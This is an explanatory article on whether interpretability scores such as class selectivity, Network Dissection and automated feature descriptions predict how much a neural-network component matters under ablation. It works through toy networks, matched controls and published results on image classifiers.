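# Interpretability scores as evidence of functional importance in neural networks

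## What interpretability scores and removal tests measure

Interpretability research studies which parts of a trained neural network respond to what, and how those parts together produce its output. Large networks have hundreds of thousands of parts or more, so researchers often rank the parts by an interpretability score, which measures how well a part's behaviour or output fits a concept or description that people understand. In an image classifier, a unit that is active on pictures of beds and little else gets a high score, while one that is active on beds, brickwork and the colour orange gets a low score.

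A high score means that a part of the network is easy to describe. People can easily infer from this, often without saying so, that the part also matters to what the network does. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point to this inference behind a common way of controlling language models, which is to amplify readable features on the assumption that they are useful for steering the model.

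Treating a neuron's interpretability score as evidence of its functional importance combines two separate questions, what the neuron represents and how relevant it is to the overall computation. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review of methods that neuroscience and machine learning share, puts these questions under different headings. Researchers can answer the first by observing the neuron's activity. To answer the second, they have to silence the neuron or otherwise alter it, and measure how much the output changes. The size of that change is the neuron's functional importance.

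### Neurons, heads and features

A component is any part of a network that researchers can both score and intervene on. The simplest is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes that sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) call both neurons and feature maps "units". When they remove a feature map, they remove the entire grid.

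Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. MLP blocks, which contain the neurons, alternate with attention layers, whose heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, transforms it, and adds the result to that token's stream. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and each adds its own term, so a researcher can remove a head by leaving its term out of the sum. Every later layer then takes the altered sum as its input.

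Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, it turns an activation vector x into a longer vector h, and then turns h back into an approximation of x:

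h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of h, which pushes most entries of h to zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The SAE approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are active at a time. Features are part of the SAE's description of the original network, not separate components of that network, and a different SAE gives different features.

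### Three families of score

The oldest of the scores in wide use comes from neuroscience. Morcos and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers as the class selectivity index. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class, find the class with the highest average, and compute

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for that preferred class and μ_rest the average over all the others. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else. Its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes gets 0, and one that is active for a single class gets 1.

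The formula divides out the strength of the response, so a unit with means of 0.006 and 0.002 gets the same 0.5 as a unit with means of 6 and 2, although it contributes a thousandth as much to the next layer if the weights are equal. The index also understates how well a unit separates groups of classes. A unit with a mean of 6 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five has a selectivity of only about 0.38, though its activation splits the classes cleanly in half. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, so they also compute mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about any of the classes.

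A second family of scores compares a component's activity with concepts that people have labelled in the data. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for these scores in *Network Dissection*. They assembled an image collection, Broden, with labels for about 1,200 objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to image size, kept the regions above the threshold, and compared those regions with the labelled area for every concept. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the images. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both, the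 score for "lamp" is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, and label it with its best-scoring concept. For regions of equal size, a score of 0.04 means an overlap of only about 8%. But a unit can score low even when its regions lie wholly inside a concept, because the activation threshold keeps those regions small. If they cover 0.5% of the area and the concept covers 5%, the score is only 0.1. Bau and colleagues note that the score also depends on the list of concepts. A unit scores badly if it matches something that people would readily recognise but that Broden lacks.

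The third family uses free descriptions instead of a fixed list. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. OpenAI then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. SAE researchers adopted this method. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model is then tested on a mix of texts that activate the feature to different degrees and random control texts. Using only the description, it predicts which texts activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is the share it gets right, so 17 correct out of 20 gives a score of 0.85.

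Several interpretability scores have similar names but different scales. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. In simulation scoring, a language model predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so chance is 0. In detection scoring, the model classifies whole passages, and chance is 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore fairly good in simulation scoring but no better than chance in detection scoring. Fuzzing is detection at the token level, where the model judges whether the tokens marked in a text are those on which the feature is active. For attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the concept consistency score counts how many of a head's five text descriptions fit the concept label that researchers gave the head.

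Researchers compute all of these numbers while the network runs unmodified. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that Network Dissection does not reveal whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. OpenAI likewise said that its own method explains a neuron from the input text "without saying anything about its downstream effects". OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely next or might keep a count of sentences. The description "active on full stops" would be accurate in either case, and also if no later layer used the neuron.

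The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues propose is a partial exception, because it depends on the model's outputs. They amplify a feature while the model writes, then measure how much this raises the probability that a second model, given the resulting text, assigns to the feature's description. But a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe, so they compare features only at a fixed strength of intervention. The score therefore measures how easy an effect is to put into words. It doesn't measure importance, which depends on the size of the effect, because they deliberately hold that size constant.

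### Importance as the effect of an intervention

Most measurements of importance use ablation, which means running the network with one component's contribution replaced by something uninformative. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write importance as a difference,

Δ = P(network without the component) − P(network)

where P is a measure of performance. With P as average error, a larger Δ means a more important component. The formula is simple, but it leaves open the task, the measure and what "without" means, and a component can be important under one set of choices and unimportant under another.

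There are three common ways to take a component out:

- Zero ablation sets its activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it had on a different input.

The effect of ablating a neuron can depend on the replacement value. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every input carries no information about the input, and mean ablation has no effect because it replaces 5 with 5. Zero ablation removes a constant that later layers were trained with, and may do considerable damage. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

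Resampling can be narrower still, because the researcher can choose the other input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, since both prompts are in English and ask for a place. A component that tracks the language would show no effect here, though it might show a large one under zero ablation. All three replacements can give later layers misleading information as well as remove useful information, so Δ can overstate what the component contributed.

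The result of a removal test depends as much on how the effect is measured as on what replaces the removed unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the drop in an image classifier's accuracy both over all test images and for each class separately. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so it can hide a large drop in one class. One of the paper's datasets has 365 scene classes. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points on one class and had no effect on the others, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.14 points.

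Zhou and colleagues therefore also report each unit's maximum class accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost on the class that its removal hurts most. This measure is biased in the other direction. Their other dataset, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes with only 50 validation images each, and a single changed prediction can move a class's accuracy by two percentage points, so the maximum drop will be above zero for almost any unit whose removal changes any predictions. The measure is more useful for comparing units than as an absolute figure.

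Researchers can measure how an intervention affects a language model without knowing the right answers. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token before and after the intervention, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. KL divergence measures any change in these probabilities, including changes that leave accuracy unchanged or improve it.

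### Necessity, sufficiency and groups

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by removing it and checking whether the behaviour suffers. A component is sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. For SAE features, researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations and checking whether the output moves towards the feature's concept. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, ablation suggests necessity only on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context. Steering often pushes a feature far past its ordinary level, so the direction may affect the output more than it does in normal use.

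Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two imaginary circuits and two runs of a model, one on a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and one on a corrupted prompt that does not. In the first circuit, the behaviour occurs only if components A and B both carry the right signal. Putting A's corrupted activation into the clean run breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. Putting A's clean activation into the corrupted run does not restore it, because B is still wrong, so A is not sufficient. In the second circuit, either signal is enough. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so A is sufficient. Corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because B still carries the right signal, so a researcher who only ran ablations would wrongly conclude that A plays no role.

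The second circuit is redundant because several components carry the same information. Such redundancy is the main reason to remove components in groups as well as individually. Removing A or B alone has no effect, but when both are removed, the behaviour disappears. The importance of a group can therefore be far greater than the sum of its members' separate effects. Morcos and colleagues remove units one at a time and also remove progressively larger numbers of them, plotting the fall in accuracy.

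With groups of neurons, researchers can also test sufficiency by keeping the group and removing its surroundings. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, define both necessity and sufficiency by zeroing neurons. A group is necessary on a prompt if zeroing it shifts the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if the shift stays at or below 0.2 when they zero the other MLP neurons in the same layers, apart from a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. They also require the prediction to change when the group is zeroed along with those other neurons, because otherwise any group would count as sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction on that prompt.

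### What a control is for

Suppose a researcher removes the 20 most readable heads from a model and its accuracy falls from 80% to 30%. We can't conclude much about readability from this drop alone, because removing any 20 heads might have reduced accuracy about as much. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly states that deleting arbitrary directions in activation space "is damaging on its own", and that a result can be interpreted only by comparing it with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

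A matched control supplies that comparison. It is a second set of components that resembles the tested set in number, layer or activity, and that the researcher chose without regard to the score. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build one for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a given task. They draw components at random from outside the circuit, with the same total and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks, and define the circuit's necessity as

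necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If removing 20 random heads had left the model in the example at 60%, the readable heads would have a necessity of (60 − 30) / 80, or about 0.38. If removing the random heads had also lowered the model to 30%, the readable heads' necessity would be zero, despite the 50-point drop when they were removed.

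Comparing equal numbers of components may not be enough. Readable components might cluster in late layers, and if late layers matter more to the task, readable components will look important because of where they are. Differences in activity can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A unit with tiny activations can have a selectivity of 1, yet setting it to zero changes almost nothing. Including many such units would make selectivity look like a useless guide to importance, even if it worked well among units with ordinary activations.

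Comparing components with high and low scores is a more direct test of whether readability indicates importance than using a random control, because a random set will contain some readable components too. This can be done by removing a group of each and comparing the effects, or by computing a rank correlation between score and effect across all components, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. A score is evidence of importance only if components with high scores have larger effects, on average, than comparable components with low scores. This must be true for the task, the measure and the kind of intervention that the claim of importance is about.

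## Why a readable component might matter, and why it might not

There are good reasons to expect removing a readable component to do more damage, on average, than removing an unreadable one. One is how training divides a network's limited space among the things it could represent, and another is where readable components tend to be in the network.

### How training could link readability to importance

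A network usually has fewer neurons than there are useful properties in its data, so it can't give every property a neuron of its own. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network that minimises its training error would share out the space. They give each property i of the input a capacity, which is the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

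C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

Here w_i is the vector of weights through which property i reaches the neurons. The capacity is 1 if w_i is at right angles to the vectors of all the other properties, and falls as w_i overlaps more with them. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one property can gain capacity only if another loses some.

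Scherlis and colleagues work out the best allocation for a small network whose task is to add up squared inputs, each multiplied by a number v_i that represents the property's importance. Properties with an importance of at least a threshold λ get a full dimension, less important ones share, and those below 2λ / (k − 1) get nothing. Here k is the kurtosis of the inputs, which is high when a property is absent from most inputs but strong where it occurs. If k is 3 or less, the best allocation has no sharing, and the most important properties get a dimension each until the dimensions run out.

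For example, with two neurons, four properties with importances of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and a kurtosis of 11, the threshold λ is 1. The first property gets a whole dimension, the next two share the other dimension, and the network does not represent the fourth. If the dimensions line up with the neurons, one neuron responds to a single property and is easy to describe, while the other responds to a mixture. By Scherlis and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error, mean ablation adds 10 to the error for the single-property neuron and 6 for the mixed one, so the more readable neuron is also the more important.

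But a property can have a dimension to itself without having a neuron to itself. In this network, rotating all the vectors together by 45 degrees leaves the output unchanged, but both neurons then respond to all three properties the network represents. Scherlis and colleagues mention such rotations but leave them aside. The argument also assumes that people have concepts for the properties that lower the error. A network might devote a whole neuron to a texture nobody has a name for, and that neuron would matter but have a low interpretability score.

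A component's position in the network may make it both readable and important. In a transformer, whatever a last-layer head adds to the residual stream goes straight into the computation of the output, and no later layer can make up for its removal. The head's effect is also often easy to put into words, because the output itself consists of words or labels. Similarly, in image classifiers, Barrett and colleagues note that units in the final layer respond to specific object categories, while it is often impossible to find a meaningful description for units in the middle layers.

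### A toy network that breaks the link

Neither argument guarantees anything about a particular component, and a handful of units is enough to make selectivity and importance come apart. Consider a dog detector with two units, u1 and u2. Both have an activation of 1 on every picture of a dog and 0 on every other picture, so both have the maximum class selectivity of 1. The network labels a picture "dog" if

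u1 + u2 − 0.5 > 0

The left side is 1.5 for dogs and −0.5 for everything else. If a researcher sets only u1 or only u2 to zero, it falls to 0.5 for dogs, still above zero, so every picture keeps its label. If the researcher zeroes both, the left side is −0.5 for every picture and the network never detects a dog. If half of the pictures show dogs, accuracy stays at 100% with one unit zeroed and falls to 50% with both zeroed.

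The null result for a single unit depends on the choice of measure and replacement value. Ablation lowers the left side from 1.5 to 0.5, which doesn't change accuracy but would show up in a measure of how far the left side is above zero. Resample ablation would also reveal the unit's effect. If u1 takes the value 1 from a dog picture while the network is processing a cat, the left side becomes 0.5 and the network labels the cat a dog.

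This is the same redundancy as in Heimersheim and Nanda's second circuit, and philosophers call it overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares it to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the same two-unit network and shows that explanations using only u1, only u2 or both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help choose between u1 and u2, because the two single-unit explanations are symmetric.

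Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any of them has some effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) has since found something close to it in three small language models. Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons from the same layers never did.

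Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons were each enough to produce the change. Either subset could produce "Simba", just as either dog unit can produce "dog". But this shows redundancy only for an answer that the experimenter induced. The result suggests the opposite for the correct answer, because overwriting either subset was enough to lose it.

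Now add a third unit to the dog detector, again with an activation of 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, but with an outgoing weight of zero:

u1 + u2 + 0 × u3 − 0.5 > 0

The selectivity of u3 is also 1. Unlike the duplicates, it stays irrelevant whether a researcher removes it alone or in a group, and whatever value replaces it. Trained networks rarely contain weights of exactly zero, but a very small weight has nearly the same effect. Class selectivity doesn't depend on the outgoing weights. Barrett and colleagues point out that research on shrinking networks has found the summed absolute size of a feature map's weights to be one of the best guides to its importance.

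Readable activity can even appear in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. It also reports its own experiment with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Information about the input can pass through a network and remain readable there even if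 the network hasn't learned to use it.

A unit can also matter even if its class selectivity is zero. Suppose two units, a and b, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the correct label is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1 (the exclusive-or function). Unit a is 1 in half of the "yes" pictures and half of the "no" pictures, so its class selectivity is (0.5 − 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. The same is true of b. Mutual information, which Morcos used as a check on selectivity, is also zero for each unit alone.

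If a researcher sets a to zero, the output follows b, which is right when a was already 0 and wrong when a was 1, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Removing either unit lowers accuracy as much as removing both. The same problem arises when statisticians select variables for a model. Data Science Central, a website for data analysts, highlights a figure from *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) with the caption "A variable useless by itself can be useful together with others".

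The example is a problem for scores that compare single units with the final answer. Although a and b have low selectivity for the output classes, they may be readable by another standard. If a responds to collars and b to leads, Network Dissection could give both a high score. Any later unit that computes the exclusive-or will also have a selectivity of 1.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder version of this in trained networks. A small network learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It got both right on new data, and its last layer computed both from the second-to-last layer in the same way. But in the second-to-last layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one for only about 5%. Most units responded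 to the easy property, and even the units with information about the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled units by their strongest response would label most of them "easy" and could miss that the network also computes the hard property.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first. Another part arises because a nonlinear function like exclusive-or has several different representations, so its signal spreads over more dimensions. As an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate steps all matter to the result but are unreadable without the key.

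### The score as evidence

A high score can be useful evidence that a component matters, though these examples show that it isn't proof. In Bayesian terms, it is evidence if high scores are more common among components that matter than among those that don't. The larger the ratio of the first rate to the second, the stronger the evidence.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model with 100 attention heads, of which 20 matter to some task. Half of those 20 have a high interpretability score, and so do a fifth of the other 80. That makes 10 + 16 = 26 heads with high scores, of which 10 matter:

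P(matters, given a high score) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.26 ≈ 0.38

A high score raises the probability that a head matters from 20% to about 38%, and a low score reduces it to 10 / 74, or about 14%. The score is informative, although most heads with high scores don't matter and half of the heads that matter have low scores. Duplicates and unused units would be among the 16 false alarms, and units like those in the exclusive-or network would be among the 10 that the score misses.

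The answer also depends heavily on how many heads matter. If only 5 of the 100 did, the same two rates would give a probability of about 12%. Researchers can't get any of these numbers from the scores alone. They have to remove components with high and low scores and measure the effect.

### Depth as a common cause

Even a real association between score and importance may be due entirely to depth, if readable attention heads cluster in late layers and late layers matter more. This might be true of CLIP, for example. The argument from position is a reason to suspect this explanation, even though it seemed to support the link between score and importance.

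The following invented numbers show how far this can go. They split the same 100 heads into 40 late ones and 60 early ones.

| Heads | Number | Number that matter | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, high score | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Late, low score | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Early, high score | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Early, low score | 54 | 0 | 0% |
| All, high score | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| All, low score | 74 | 10 | 14% |

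The totals are the same as in the previous example, but high-scoring late heads are no more likely to matter than other late heads, and no early heads matter. Depth therefore accounts for the entire association between score and importance. The scores would still help someone who didn't know each head's depth. Someone who did could ignore the scores and pick late heads, and would be right 50% of the time, compared with 38% when picking heads with high scores.

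The remedy is to compare components within the same layer, or to draw the controls from the same layers, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) does. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports a relationship that holds within layers. Its score measures how strongly a component's output acts on later parts of the model. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, the within-layer rank correlation between this score and the damage from cutting the connection was 0.86 for connections to attention heads and 0.90 for connections to MLP blocks. Differences between layers can't explain these correlations. However, they aren't evidence about readability, because the score measures a component's influence on other components, not how easy it is to describe.

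In one study of a computer chip, a common cause probably produced misleading labels, and researchers could check the labels against the truth. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which engineers understand completely, down to its 3,510 transistors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of it. They ran three video games on the simulated chip (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated a transistor switching from off to on like a neuron firing.

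Jonas and Kording then plotted how often each transistor fired against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clear peak. These would be brightness detectors by the usual standards of neuroscience, but the researchers knew from the chip's design that the tuned transistors they examined had no direct connection with pixel brightness. They think the tuning probably reflects different stages of the game, which would affect both the picture and the transistors' activity.

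Jonas and Kording also removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game may need to start and another may not, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is not a "Donkey Kong transistor".

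The study doesn't test whether tuned transistors are more important than untuned ones. Over two-fifths of all transistors are essential to all three games, so a transistor tuned to brightness could easily be one of them, but its label would still be wrong. A score can therefore pick out an important component even when the description behind the score is wrong about why the component matters. Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalising from a processor to a brain, and the same caution applies to trained networks, which nobody designed part by part. But the chip should have been the easier case, because it has a single type of transistor and no randomness.

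### Intuition and testable claims

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research has too often relied on intuition and visualisation instead of testing hypotheses. A striking picture of what a neuron responds to gives people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not the picture is faithful. It also encourages them to assume that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the network's behaviour, which the picture can't establish. Leavitt and Morcos recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

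One of their examples is a neuron that responds to images of random noise, like television static. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it most. They also discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after researchers replaced all of the network's weights with random ones. The maps looked plausible largely because they traced the edges of objects, which people also find important.

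Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn an idea about selective neurons into a testable hypothesis. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. A prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they could exist without doing anything, like u3 in the toy network. A better hypothesis is that removing selective neurons will reduce accuracy. Their strongest version is that removing neurons selective for curves, for example, will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. They compare this with a rival hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a selective combination should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

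The duplicate dog units show why the rival hypothesis is needed. Removing u1 or u2 alone leaves accuracy unchanged, so a researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that selectivity for dogs doesn't matter. Removing the combination u1 + u2 sets both units to zero on dogs, and detection fails. Only the strong version of the hypothesis, not the simpler one about single removals, gives the right answer for this network.

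One could reply that readable units are still a reasonable place to look first. Leavitt and Morcos largely agree, calling intuition "an indispensable first step" towards hypotheses that researchers then test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy properties that stand out in a network's activations play an important causal role in its behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. This is a reason to start with individual neurons, though not specifically with the most readable ones.

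In the Bayesian example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher who tests the 26 heads with high scores will find 10 that matter, compared with about 5 if they test 26 of the 100 heads at random. But the other 10 heads that matter have low scores, so a researcher who chooses by score will never test them. Lampinen and colleagues call this a "streetlight effect", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Even careful removal experiments don't correct it, because researchers usually choose what to remove with the same tools and so miss the same components.

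## Removing selective units from image classifiers

Researchers had pointed to selective units in image classifiers for years, and some had removed units from networks, but Morcos and colleagues found no earlier study that compared a unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it. In 2018, they tested whether more selective units mattered more. They found almost no relationship between selectivity and damage in one network, and in another, removing more selective units did less damage. Other researchers soon repeated the experiment with different measures of damage and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion.

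### The first direct test

Morcos and colleagues studied why some networks generalise, meaning they do well on new data, while others memorise their training examples. They forced some networks to memorise by shuffling the labels of the training images, then removed units from both kinds of network in random order. Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, it also fell faster in the five that generalised worst than in the five that generalised best. Since the networks that generalised better depended less on individual units, Morcos and colleagues asked whether the selective units that other researchers often highlighted contributed much to accuracy.

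The researchers used a small fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), 11-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. For each unit, they computed the class selectivity index on the test images, fixed the unit's activation at zero, and recorded how much the network's loss rose. The loss is the error measure that training minimises, and it reflects changes in the network's confidence as well as its answers. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting feature maps to their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

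In the MNIST network, the Spearman rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss when the unit was removed was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information gave similar results to the selectivity index.

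Depth probably contributes to the negative correlation between selectivity and importance. In the convolutional networks, selectivity rises from early to late layers, while removing a unit does more damage in early layers, so a correlation across the whole network will tend to be negative. But Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation within each layer. In the CIFAR-10 networks, early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

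Early layers are poorly suited to testing class selectivity. Their feature maps mostly respond to simple patterns that many classes share, and a map that favours one class may just have a narrow use. The result for later layers is stronger evidence against the idea that interpretable units matter, because those layers contain the units that people can most easily label with a class.

The summed size of a feature map's weights predicts its importance well, so Morcos and colleagues checked whether selective maps had larger weights. They found no correlation between selectivity and weight size in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

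They concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that methods for understanding networks through such units might be misleading. They acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes but not for features that several classes share, such as wheels or fur.

### Damage to individual classes

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding about overall performance but disagreed about what it implied. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network, and from ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ImageNet network that Morcos had used. They trained one version of each network on ImageNet and another on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In the AlexNet trained on Places, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered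 accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

An overall drop of 0.2 points means the drops for the 365 classes add up to about 73 points, 38 of which come from youth hostels and bedrooms alone.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes can hide even larger losses. If removing a unit makes a network miss 25 more of the 50 ambulance pictures, overall accuracy falls by only

25 / 50,000 = 0.05 percentage points

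If the network also gets one more picture right in each of 25 other classes, overall accuracy doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues found small gains of this kind in classes with no apparent connection to what the removed unit responded to. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also gives such gains as a reason overall accuracy may not change when accuracy on one class falls.

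Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues tested each unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. For more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point for every unit.

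The largest of 365 drops will be sizeable partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control. They rotated a layer's activations, which mixes the units together, set one coordinate of the rotated activations to zero, and rotated them back. This removes a random combination of units instead of a single unit. The largest class drops were smaller than those from removing single units, so chance doesn't explain why the damage from removing a unit is so concentrated. Removing a random combination also reduced overall accuracy less, but the difference was tiny.

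In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing units with high class selectivity tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Network Dissection scores followed the same pattern, though their relationship with the largest class drop was weaker. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that units matching a visual concept spread their contribution over many classes. The summed size of a unit's weights predicted both the overall drop and the largest class drop.

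Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's scores predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points, fitted a simple classifier to the units of three copies, and tested it on the units of the other two. The classifier identified the right class for 38.1% of units when given each unit's selectivity for every class, and for 38.7% when given the Network Dissection scores. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time. The scores are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a unit's function, although the classifier's predictions were still wrong for about three in five units.

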